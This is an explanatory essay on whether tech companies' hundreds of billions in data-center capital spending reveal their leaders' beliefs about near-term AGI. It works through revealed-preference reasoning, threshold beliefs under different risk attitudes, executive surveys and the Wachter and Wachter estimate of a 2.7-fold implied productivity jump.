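# What corporate AI spending reveals about beliefs in AGI

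## What is the argument from AI spending to belief?

Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Many observers take this as evidence that the companies' leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. The spending is mostly capital expenditure (capex), or spending on assets that last more than a year. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of it. Analysts call these five companies the hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud and data-center operations.

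The appeal of the inference is easy to see. An executive who predicts AGI in an interview loses very little if the prediction turns out wrong. Economists call such statements cheap talk: they cost the speaker nothing and bind the speaker to nothing. Signing for a data center costs billions, so an outsider should learn more from the signature than from the interview. Put that briefly, the argument sounds almost self-evident, but written out it needs quite a few premises:

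1. What executives say about AGI costs them little, so it is weak evidence of what they believe.
2. The companies are spending their own money, and they lose most of it if AGI fails to arrive.
3. The people who decide on the spending are trying to make money for the owners, and they judge the odds soundly.
4. They act on their own view of AI, and not on what their rivals are doing.
5. Spending on this scale pays only if AGI is likely, and only if it comes before the equipment wears out.
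6. The sooner leaders expect AGI, the more they want to spend.
7. Therefore the leaders of these companies believe that AGI is near.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, though it applies just as well to executives who play AGI down. The argument depends most on premise 5. A company can spend heavily on a technology without expecting it to be transformative, so the argument needs some reason to think that ordinary commercial success wouldn't cover the cost. Whether it would depends on what the money buys and how much the investment has to earn.

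### What the money buys and what it has to earn

A data center is a building with a very large power supply and cooling system, full of servers that hold the chips on which AI models run. These parts age at very different rates. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes a breakdown Alphabet gave investors in October 2026. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35% went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. These are the periods over which Alphabet spreads the cost in its accounts, and a chip may lose its commercial value sooner or later than that. Still, they give premise 5 a rough deadline, because most of what Alphabet installed in late 2026 has to pay for itself by about 2032.

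Economists use two closely related quantities to work out how much it has to earn in that time. Net present value (NPV) is the discounted value of an investment's expected returns minus its cost. The user cost of capital is the yearly return an asset must earn to cover its depreciation and investors' required return.

Suppose a company buys a server for $100,000, the server loses a sixth of its price in the first year, and investors require a return of 10% a year. At the end of the year the server is worth about $83,000, and the investors want $110,000. The server therefore has to earn about $27,000 after electricity and staff costs, of which $17,000 covers depreciation and $10,000 goes to the investors. This $27,000, or 27% of the price, is the user cost. If the server earns exactly this much, its NPV is zero, because $27,000 plus the remaining $83,000 makes $110,000, which is worth $100,000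 today when discounted at 10%. The purchase is worth making if the company expects the server to earn more.

For a building that lasts 25 years, the same calculation gives 14%. A mix in Alphabet's proportions gives about 22%, so $100 billion of capex has to bring in roughly $22 billion in its first year, after running costs. The 10% is an illustrative assumption, but depreciation makes up more than half of the 22% and doesn't depend on it.

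Of course, nobody knows in advance what a server will earn, and this is where belief comes in. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, write the rule for a company that maximises its value as

expected marginal product of capital = *r* + *δ*

where the marginal product is what one more unit of capital adds to output, *r* is the required return and *δ* is the rate of depreciation. An outsider can estimate the right-hand side fairly well. The left-hand side is an expectation in somebody's head, and if the company follows the rule, the outsider can work back to it. Wachter and Wachter do so for the whole AI sector, and arrive at a jump in productivity by a factor of about 2.7.

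### How much the companies are spending

Capex at the five hyperscalers was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then grew by a factor of two and a half in two years. In the table below, the figures up to 2025 are from Wachter and Wachter, who used company filings and earnings disclosures. The last column shows four companies' plans as of the end of October 2026, which Fitzgerald collected. For Oracle, it shows the $55.7 billion the company spent in its fiscal year to May 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*.

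| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 56 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 776–796 |

The columns don't line up perfectly, since Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, and the companies define capex differently. Other sources give different totals. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives up to $828 billion for 2026, but leaves out Oracle and includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the same five companies' 2025 total at nearly $500 billion, compared with $381 billion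 in the table. Epoch AI's figure also includes new finance leases, under which a company takes on equipment and pays for it over several years.

Not all of this spending is for AI. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* points out that Amazon's total includes warehouses, trucks and a satellite network. The credit research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 would go to AI infrastructure. Silicon Canals, a technology site, applied that share to the four largest spenders and got about $540 billion. In 2022 and 2023, the companies were already spending a flat $150 billion a year on cloud computing, logistics and offices, so it's mainly the increase since then that needs a special explanation.

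The increase is very large. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at 0.6% of US gross domestic product in 2022 and a forecast 2.4% in 2026, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the companies also build abroad. The hyperscalers accounted for 13% of capex by companies in the S&P 500, a stock index of large companies, in 2020 and 30% in 2025. Analysts expect that share to reach 52% by 2028, according to forecasts compiled by S&P Global (2026).

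The spending is also straining the companies' finances, which lends some support to premise 2. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

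Headlines often mix yearly capex with the much larger total of future spending commitments. The five hyperscalers have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg tally that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have yet to begin, some of them 30 years long, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet alone reports $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations. Adding these commitments to capex would count some spending twice, because an order for chips is a commitment when the company signs it and capex when the chips arrive. The $3 trillion also covers energy and some items unrelated to data centers, such as content deals. It is about four times 2026 capex, but it is spread over decades.

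### From tastes to beliefs

Economists have long inferred what people want or believe from what they choose rather than what they say, a method called revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 because economists explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that buyers got from them, but nobody could measure utility. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. A shopper who buys basket A when basket B costs no more reveals a preference for A over B. If the same shopper later buys B when A costs no more, the two choices conflict. As long as the choices stay consistent, an economist can use enough of them, at enough different prices, to work out how the shopper ranks the baskets without asking about satisfaction.

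This procedure produces a ranking of tastes. Beliefs hardly matter, because the shopper knows what is in the basket. A company that orders a data center in 2026 doesn't know what computing power will sell for in 2030, and its order depends both on how much it would gain from success and on how likely it thinks success is. Similarly, someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain, or may just hate getting wet. To infer a belief from the choice, the observer has to already know the gains and losses, or assume them. Wachter and Wachter call theirs a revealed preference argument and openly assume that their firms maximise value. People who make the inference in conversation usually make the same assumption without mentioning it.

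### A "market-implied" probability of AGI

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, states the inference explicitly in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025). He asks readers to imagine a "market-implied AGI probability" that depends on total data-center capex, and a "science-implied" probability that scientists reach by reasoning from first principles. He thought the two were diverging in 2025, because capex kept rising while prominent researchers were pushing back their predicted dates for AGI. He ties capex to AGI with a strong form of premise 5. Companies were by then talking about 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers, and he wrote that "nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments".

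AI revenues at the time show why he thought so. Cahn put annual revenue at more than $12 billion for ChatGPT and more than $5 billion for the AI developer Anthropic. By the rough calculation above, that $17 billion would cover the first-year cost of less than $80 billion of capex, even if running the models cost nothing. But the hyperscalers also earn money from AI through cloud services and advertising, and revenue in a young industry can grow quickly. A reader of the essay replied that if AI agents raised world output by 3% and cut the world's wage bill by 1%, the gain would be well over $3 trillion a year, even without AGI. That reply is too generous, because AI companies would capture only part of the gain. But even a modest part would pay for a lot of servers, and Cahn's essay doesn't rule this out.

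Cahn, an investor, asks what would have to happen for the money to be earned back. An answer would not by itself be a claim about what any executive believes. He gives no formula for the market-implied probability and thinks it is too high, so he treats the spending as a bet that may well go wrong rather than as evidence about AGI. He also doesn't apply the inference to every company. He saw Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave (which rents out AI computing power) as going all in on AGI, while Microsoft and Amazon seemed to him to be pursuing wider adoption of models that already worked. Amazon, which he leaves out of the inference, has the largest capex plan of the five for 2026.

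### Four beliefs that people run together

Cahn's distinction between adoption and AGI can be refined. A company that places a large order for chips could be acting on any of at least four beliefs: that demand for AI will grow, that scaling will keep working, that AGI will come, and that it will come by a given date.

The most ordinary belief that could explain the spending is that demand will keep growing. Amazon told investors in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) in the companies' quarterly remarks, found none from Amazon or Alphabet. This is weak evidence about what their leaders privately expect, because remarks on an earnings call don't commit a company to anything, and the audience wants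 to hear about revenue. But the demand seems real. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, is growing much faster than supply. A company could build for those customers without having any opinion about AGI.

Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power to train and run them. Someone can expect scaling to continue for years and still doubt that it will lead to AGI. It is also possible to be confident that AGI will come but see little reason to buy chips for it now. Cahn comes close to this view. He suspects that AGI may be a problem for science rather than engineering, and that spending heavily on ever larger language models could make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years by drawing researchers away from other ideas.

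When investors expect AGI to arrive is a separate question. *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025) forecast a year of delays for data centers and AGI, but faster adoption by users. An investor with those expectations would push back the date of AGI and could raise the forecast for AI revenue at the same time. Because servers last about six years, whether the next order is expected to be profitable depends on the revenue forecast rather than the expected date of AGI.

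## Why can beliefs not be read straight off an investment?

Even an observer who knows which of these beliefs matters can't tell from the size of a company's investment how strongly its leaders hold it. The investment depends on how likely the leaders think success is, what they think success and failure would be worth, how much risk they are willing to take, and how much they are able to buy. One number isn't enough to work out four unknowns. Economists call this an identification problem. Several explanations fit the same data equally well, and measuring the data more precisely doesn't help to choose between them.

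Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from the ultimatum game. One player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, they split the money that way, and otherwise neither gets anything. People often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that they care about fairness. But a player who cares only about money may also offer half. Suppose this player has $100 and thinks that an offer of $40 has a 40% chance of acceptance, an offer of $50 has a 50% chance, and so on. Offering $40 earns $24 on average (a 40% chance of keeping $60), offering $50 earns $25, and offering $60 earns $24, so $50 is the best offer. Manski works through six types of player, who combine two kinds of preferences with three kinds of expectations. Four of the six, including both selfish and fair-minded players, offer exactly half.

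Inferring beliefs about AGI from capital spending has the same problem in reverse. The experimenters made assumptions about the players' expectations to infer their preferences, whereas someone who infers a belief from a data center makes assumptions about the payoffs.

### One investment, several thresholds

For example, an investment might cost 100 and return 400 if it succeeds. If it fails, the company recovers 20 by selling the equipment. Both returns are already discounted. Compared with keeping the money, the company gains 300 or loses 80.

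Start with a risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome. If *p* is the probability of success, the investment is worth making when

300*p* > 80(1 − *p*), or *p* > 80/380 ≈ 21%

This 21% is the threshold belief, the lowest probability of success at which a given investment is worth making.

Now take a company whose total wealth is 120 and which has logarithmic utility. This means that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to it, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. After paying for the investment it has 20 left, so it ends up with 420 if the investment succeeds and 40 if it fails. It should invest when

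*p* ln 420 + (1 − *p*) ln 40 > ln 120

*p* > ln(120/40) / ln(420/40) ≈ 1.099 / 2.351 ≈ 47%

The threshold is so much higher because success multiplies the company's wealth by 3.5 and failure divides it by 3. With logarithmic utility, the gain and the loss are almost equal in size, so the company needs nearly even odds of success.

An observer who sees only the purchase can't tell whether it implies a belief of at least 21% or at least 47%. The gap between these thresholds depends heavily on how much of its wealth the company is betting. With wealth of 1,200 instead of 120, the same formula gives a threshold of 24%, close to the risk-neutral 21%. A data center therefore reveals more about the beliefs of a small company that stakes most of its wealth on it than about Microsoft's, provided the small company would bear the loss itself.

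The observer could also have the payoffs wrong. If the company's leaders privately expect success to return 1,000 rather than 400, the risk-neutral threshold drops to 80/980, or about 8%. Even if the observer's numbers are all correct, the purchase shows only the minimum probability the company assigns to success. A risk-neutral company will buy whether it thinks success has a 22% chance or is certain.

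### Bets on AGI

An observer who could design the choices, and not just watch them, could avoid some of these problems. The statistician Leonard Savage worked out how in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The observer could offer an executive a choice between $1,000 if AGI arrives by 2032 and $1,000 if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row. Winning and losing have the same results in both bets, so the executive's attitude to risk can't explain a preference. An executive who picks the coin must think that AGI by 2032 has less than a one in eight chance. With longer series of tosses, the observer can construct a bet with almost any odds and adjust them until the executive has no preference.

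Savage proved that if a person's choices among such bets satisfy certain axioms, mostly about consistency, they choose as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. But as Manski points out, someone can satisfy all the axioms and still have expectations that are badly wrong.

The method has a more serious problem when the bet is about AGI, because it assumes $1,000 is worth the same to the executive whether or not AGI has arrived. Economists call each way the world could turn out a state, and they call utility state-dependent when the value of money differs between states. An extra $1,000 might matter little if AGI makes most goods very cheap, or if governments respond by redistributing wealth. But it could matter more than it does today if AGI wipes out most wages and brings high returns to people who own capital.

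Suppose the executive is indifferent between the bet on AGI and a bet with a 20% chance of winning. The observer would conclude that the executive gives AGI a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. But what the bets really show is

odds implied by the bets = odds the executive believes × (value of money with AGI / value of money without AGI)

If money is worth half as much after AGI, the executive's real odds are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If money is worth twice as much, they are 1 to 8, or 11%. Offering more bets for money can't separate the probability of AGI from the value of money after it, because the appeal of any bet on AGI depends on the two multiplied together.

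Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that treating an outcome as equally valuable to a person in every state of the world is a tacit convention, which Savage's axioms don't imply. So the probabilities an economist derives from someone's bets may not be that person's beliefs, even though they are unique given the convention. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler keep Savage's general framework but drop the convention, and the probabilities are no longer unique.

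The same adjustment applies to the investment that costs 100. If success comes only with AGI, and money is worth half as much to the owners after AGI, the gain of 300 counts as 150 and the threshold becomes 80/230. The table shows how much the threshold changes even though the purchase and its payoffs stay the same.

| Company | Threshold belief |
|---|---|
| Risk neutral, money worth twice as much after success | 12% |
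| Risk neutral | 21% |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth 1,200 | 24% |
| Risk neutral, money worth half as much after success | 35% |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth 120 | 47% |

Theorists have tried to restore unique probabilities by adding information. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two such attempts and finds that one still depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, while the other gives a unique answer. But the extra information concerns hypothetical preferences, such as whether the executive would rather have $1,000 in a world with AGI or $2,000 in a world without it. Nobody can offer that choice, so the observer would have to ask the executive which they would prefer.

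### Buying less than a believer wants

So far the company could only take the investment or leave it. Real companies usually decide how much to buy, and the amount can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the company with wealth 120 and logarithmic utility can invest any amount on the same terms. Each extra unit it invests adds 3 to its wealth if the investment succeeds and takes away 0.8 if it fails. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit of wealth is worth 1 divided by the wealth the company already has. The company therefore stops at exactly 100 if

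*p* × 3/420 = (1 − *p*) × 0.8/40, or *p* ≈ 74%

The same purchase of 100 shows a belief of at least 47% if the company had to take it or leave it, and a belief of 74% if it could choose the amount.

But companies often can't buy as much as they want. Suppose this one, with its belief of 74%, wants to invest 100 but its suppliers can deliver only 60. An observer who treats 60 as a free choice will get a belief of 53% from the same equation. A company that was 95% sure of success would also have ended up with 60, so the observer can safely conclude only that the company's belief is at least 53%.

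In practice, credit seems to limit AI companies less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points to nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centers and chips, a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Physical inputs look scarcer. Data centers need sites with permits and large grid connections, and Anthropic's partners worked with several developers at once partly to secure enough of them.

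If the hyperscalers are also close to such limits, they might have spent even more if they could, so their capex gives a lower bound on their confidence. This is a point in favor of inferring strong beliefs from the spending. However, the confidence is in whatever makes the data centers profitable, which may be ordinary demand for AI rather than AGI.

Constraints can also increase spending. A company that has ordered chips for later delivery may have to pay for them even if its leaders have since become less confident. Capex in 2026 partly reflects what people believed when they signed the contracts.

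### Asking people what they expect

Economists usually deal with the identification problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that decision makers know the true probabilities and only their preferences are left to infer. Manski finds this assumption implausible in most cases. Students deciding whether to go to college, for example, have to estimate how much a degree will raise their earnings, and labor economists with far more data disagree about that. The assumption is even less plausible for AGI, because there are no past cases to learn from. It would also be useless here, since it stipulates the executives' beliefs, which are what the observer wants to find out.

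Manski instead proposes measuring expectations directly, by asking survey respondents for the probability of events that matter to them, such as losing their job. Economists can then combine these stated beliefs with data on choices to infer preferences. When people don't have a precise probability in mind, Manski suggests asking for a range. An executive could then put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 10% to 50%, without having to invent a single number.

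A survey answer, like a prediction in an interview, puts no money at stake, and the argument from spending was supposed to avoid relying on such statements. But someone who answers a confidential survey has little to gain by exaggerating, whereas a chief executive talking to investors may have a lot to gain. Researchers can also test whether the answers are informative by checking whether they predict what companies do.

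Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, ran this test with a quarterly Duke University survey that asks chief financial officers (CFOs) of US companies by what percentage they expect their earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. Across 56 quarters, when the CFOs as a group expected one percentage point more earnings growth, they planned about 0.6 points more investment growth. Actual investment growth over the following year was higher by about the same amount. Controlling for recent cash flow hardly changed the result for planned investment, so the CFOs weren't simply planning to spend whatever money had come in. The link between expectations and actual investment is less robust, falling from about 0.6 to 0.2 when several controls are included at once.

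The results for individual companies are more relevant to AI spending than the aggregate results, but they are much noisier. In the aggregate data, the CFOs' expectations and a time trend accounted for 62% of the variation in planned investment growth. When Gennaioli and colleagues followed individual companies over time, expectations accounted for about 10% of the variation in planned investment growth and only 4% in actual investment growth. Expectations clearly matter for investment, but a jump in one company's capex is poor evidence of what its CFO expects. The survey results also don't establish that the expectations are correct, and these CFOs tended to be too optimistic after profitable years.

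### Surveys and experiments on AI

A correlation between beliefs and investment doesn't show whether beliefs drive investment or something else drives both. Experiments that randomly vary beliefs can help distinguish the two. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave randomly chosen companies in a large German survey information about documented productivity gains from AI and about how many companies in their industry had adopted it. These companies became more optimistic about AI's potential. A year later, they were more likely to have adopted AI, but only if the person who had answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions.

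In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues changed a different belief, about how many similar companies had invested in AI. In late 2025, they asked 3,316 companies in 12 European Union countries to guess the share, and most guessed too low. They then gave the correct figures to a randomly chosen half. Those companies planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3% for the rest. The researchers estimate that when a company expects one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI, it raises AI's share of its own investment by 0.57 percentage points.

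This is good evidence that beliefs affect planned investment, but it makes beliefs harder to infer from investment. The companies planned to spend more on AI after learning about other companies, without being told anything about what AI would be able to do. They may have taken their peers' spending as a sign that AI works, or worried about falling behind. An outsider who saw only the higher spending might have attributed it to greater optimism about the technology.

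Preferences can also hide beliefs. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some watched a video about AI's productivity benefits, some watched one about its potential to displace workers, and a control group watched an unrelated one. The productivity video had no significant average effect on how much AI the managers intended to adopt. The displacement video reduced intended adoption by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect. A manager who reacts this way may be convinced that AI can do the work but dislike the consequences, so someone who looked only at adoption could mistake that manager for a skeptic.

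Executives expect modest gains from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 90% reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their company over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, and US executives expected 2.25%. These gains are useful but far smaller than most people would expect from AGI. The regular questions in the US part of the survey already use Manski's method, asking executives to assign probabilities to different outcomes for their own sales and employment over the next year.

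Most of these companies also spend very little on AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 US financial executives in late 2025. The median company with at least 500 workers expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller company expected to spend $12,500. Most of the money was for subscriptions, services and training. The executives also believed AI had raised productivity by more than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers think the revenue may come later, but the gap is also a reason not to take the executives' estimates too literally.

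Poor results don't necessarily stop companies from spending more. TechSpot's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026* reports on a survey of more than 350 chief executives by the advisory firm Teneo, also in late 2025. In the survey, 68% planned to raise AI spending in 2026, although fewer than half of their current projects had paid off. The executives may expect later projects to do better, or they may have other reasons to keep going, and it's impossible to tell which from their plans alone.

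These answers are all about a year old, which is a long time in this industry. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to more than $47 billion, so some customers must have become much more willing to pay.

The surveys also cover the wrong companies for the question about AGI. Baslandze and colleagues say their data describe the typical company, not the small group that builds AI infrastructure. That group would be hard to survey anonymously because there are only five hyperscalers. An executive who thought AGI unlikely might worry that saying so would hurt the share price, and the answer would then be little more reliable than a remark on an earnings call. To connect the answers to an order for chips, a researcher would also need to know not only when the executive expects AGI, but how much revenue the executive expects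 over the life of the chips, with and without AGI.

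## What do the investment figures imply if the firms are maximising value?

Economists can try to infer how much revenue executives expect by assuming that the executives invest sensibly. Wachter and Wachter do this for the five hyperscalers together. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, agreed on a conference call that sensible investment is an a priori assumption. If the companies were investing without thinking about the future, she said, "that would be a problem for our story", according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026).

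### How much capital a company wants

The model splits the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's yearly output *Y* depends on its capital stock *K* and its productivity *z*:

*Y* = *z*^(1 − *α*) × *K*^*α*

Here *α* is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, which Wachter and Wachter set at one third. With that value, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26% if productivity stays the same, so each extra server adds less than the one before. The companies stop buying when the marginal product of capital has fallen to the user cost:

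*α* × (*z*/*K*)^(1 − *α*) = *r* + *δ*

Economists call this the first-order condition. It is the investment rule from earlier, with a formula in place of the words "marginal product". Solving it for *K* gives the stock the companies want:

optimal *K* = *z* × (*α* / (*r* + *δ*))^(1/(1 − *α*))

The paper uses a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, so each dollar of AI capital has to earn 40 cents a year. The 25% depreciation rate corresponds to a four-year life, which is shorter than the six years Alphabet uses in its accounts.

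The required return looks like the weakest number here. It comes from the fund manager Vanguard, whose own range is 10% to 25%. But the estimate of productivity doesn't depend on it. At 10%, the companies would want 22% more capital before a jump in productivity and also 22% more after it, so the ratio between the two stocks would be the same. Dividing one optimal stock by the other cancels *r* + *δ* and leaves

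*K* after / *K* before = *z* after / *z* before

An outsider can therefore infer from the growth of the capital stock how much the companies believe productivity has grown.

The cancellation works only if the required return stays constant. If it had fallen from 15% to 10% over the period, cheaper finance would explain part of the growth in capital, and the paper's estimate would drop from 2.7 to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen, which would push the estimate up.

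### Where the factor of 2.7 comes from

The calculation starts in 2022, when capex was $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies were only replacing equipment as it wore out. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year, replacement of $155 billion means a stock of $620 billion. They then suppose that productivity jumps by a factor *B* before 2024, that the companies close the whole gap in the first year, and that they spend the next three years replacing what wears out. In billions of dollars, their investment from 2024 to 2027 is

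2,452 = 155 + 620(*B* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620*B*

The 155 is for replacing old equipment in the first year, 620(*B* − 1) is for expanding the stock, and the last term is for maintaining the larger stock for three years. Solving gives *B* ≈ 2.69.

With this value in the equation, only about $1,050 billion of the total goes on expansion. The other $1,400 billion replaces equipment that wears out, so the result depends heavily on the depreciation rate. At 15%, the same method gives a factor of 2.2. The timing also matters, because the companies didn't do all their catching up in 2024. Most of the spending comes late in the period, so much of the equipment will still be fairly new at the end of 2027. Depreciating each year's purchases at 25% leaves a stock of about $2.2 trillion, or 3.5 times the 2022 stock. In slides about the paper, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for spending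 that comes late.

The inputs are of very different quality:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capex in 2022, 2024 and 2025 | $155, $226 and $381 billion | Company filings |
| Capex in 2026 | $755 billion | Mostly company forecasts |
| Capex in 2027 | $1,090 billion | The paper's own estimate |
| Depreciation of AI capital | 25% a year | Assumption |
| Required return | 15% a year | Assumption, with no effect on the 2.7 |
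| Capital's share of output | One third | Assumption |
| Chance of a further boom, in each of 2029 and 2030 | 50% | Assumption |
| Chance of a boom in each later year | 4% | Inferred from stock prices |

The estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the four-year total, and no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts and leases. For example, Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, rose from $93 billion to $197 billion in nine months. So far, later evidence supports the estimate. In October 2026, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a trillion dollars, close to the paper's estimate of $985 billion. If capex in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, the factor would still be 2.4.

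### What a factor of 2.7 means

On the conference call, Jessica Wachter said that people on social media may have misunderstood the paper, since the 2.7 productivity figure applies to AI capital and not to the whole economy. Once the companies have built all the capital they want, the sector's output, capital and profits are all 2.7 times as large as before, but each dollar of capital earns the same 40 cents.

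The companies must therefore expect the sector to grow to about 2.7 times its size. The model does not specify the cause of that growth. Its *z* covers labor as well as technology, and the capex figures do not distinguish better AI from stronger demand for computing in general.

Wachter and Wachter also say that their method finds the boom managers believe has occurred, which may differ from the actual one. Telecommunications companies in the late 1990s laid far more fiber-optic cable than demand justified at the time, and the same method would have found a large boom there too. Given the other assumptions, the 2.7 is best read as a minimum for the belief, because companies would need to expect more for their last dollar of investment to earn more than it cost. As a measure of AI's true productivity, it could easily be too high. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics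 of AI, points out that overbuilding would inflate it, and so would companies racing to get ahead of each other.

The paper addresses the worry about races by repeating the calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor in 2027.

| Company | Capex in 2022, $ billions | Capex 2024–2027, $ billions | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 |
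| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |

Every company's factor is large, so the group's result isn't produced by adding up five companies that each expect to win the same customers. But the differences between the factors are weak evidence of which company is most optimistic about AI. Amazon's factor is low partly because its 2022 spending was already high and included warehouses and trucks. Oracle's is high because it spent so little that year, and would be below 4 if measured from its 2023 spending. Microsoft's factor is also higher than Meta's, which doesn't match David Cahn's impression that Meta was going all in on AGI and Microsoft wasn't.

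### Three scenarios with the same spending

So far the companies have only been catching up with a boom that has already happened. Wachter and Wachter add the possibility of more booms, each multiplying productivity by 2.7 again. They assume that from 2024 to 2027 the companies see practically no chance of another boom. They then assume a 50% chance of a boom in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030, which gives three scenarios. The last column, from their slides, shows how much the sector's capital earns per year before depreciation.

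| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI share of the economy | Cumulative GDP growth from AI by 2030 | Earnings of AI capital, $ billions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 680 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 1,830 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 4,930 |

This growth comes on top of normal growth in the rest of the economy. The figures leave out any benefit to other industries from cheaper AI, so they could understate the growth from a given boom. Jessica Wachter compared the moderate scenario, in annual terms, to the information technology boom of the 1990s. The growth in that scenario is still far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, based on the tasks AI can do, that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years.

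The 50% represents ignorance. "The best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip," Wachter said on the call. The assumption is still bold, because it makes at least one more boom 75% likely within two years. Windfall Trust treats the transformative and singularity scenarios as tail scenarios and considers the moderate one the most useful for decisions.

After 2030, the yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump drops to 4%, a figure based on the stock market. If the S&P 500 returns about 8% a year overall and has a dividend yield of about 1%, its dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump also gives average growth of about 7%. The paper is applying the growth that investors seem to expect from 500 companies across all industries to the AI sector alone, so its projections to 2050 are much more speculative than the 2.7 figure.

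Investment through 2028 is the same in every scenario, because the companies have to decide before they know whether the 2029 boom will happen. In the simplest version of the model, they invest $1,715 billion in 2028, then $741 billion in 2029 without a boom or $5,758 billion with one. The spending to date therefore can't show whether the companies expect AI to add 5% to GDP or 58%.

This is partly true by construction, since Wachter and Wachter attribute all the spending through 2027 to the first boom. They acknowledge that some of it may anticipate later booms. Their formula shows what that would change. If the companies see a chance *p* that productivity will jump by a factor *B* next year, they want more capital now, and *α* in the formula for the optimal stock gets multiplied by

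(1 − *p*) + *p* × *B*^(1 − *α*)

A small chance of a huge jump can then justify as much capital as a smaller jump that has already happened. One example of a huge jump is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. That is about $52 trillion a year, roughly 60 times the AI sector's output before the boom, and it exceeds even their singularity scenario. Each row below gives the same optimal capital stock, 2.7 times the original.

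| Productivity jump so far | Chance of a jump next year | Size of that jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 0% | – |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 1.9 times |
| None | 50% | 4.9 times |
| None | 6.5% | 60 times |

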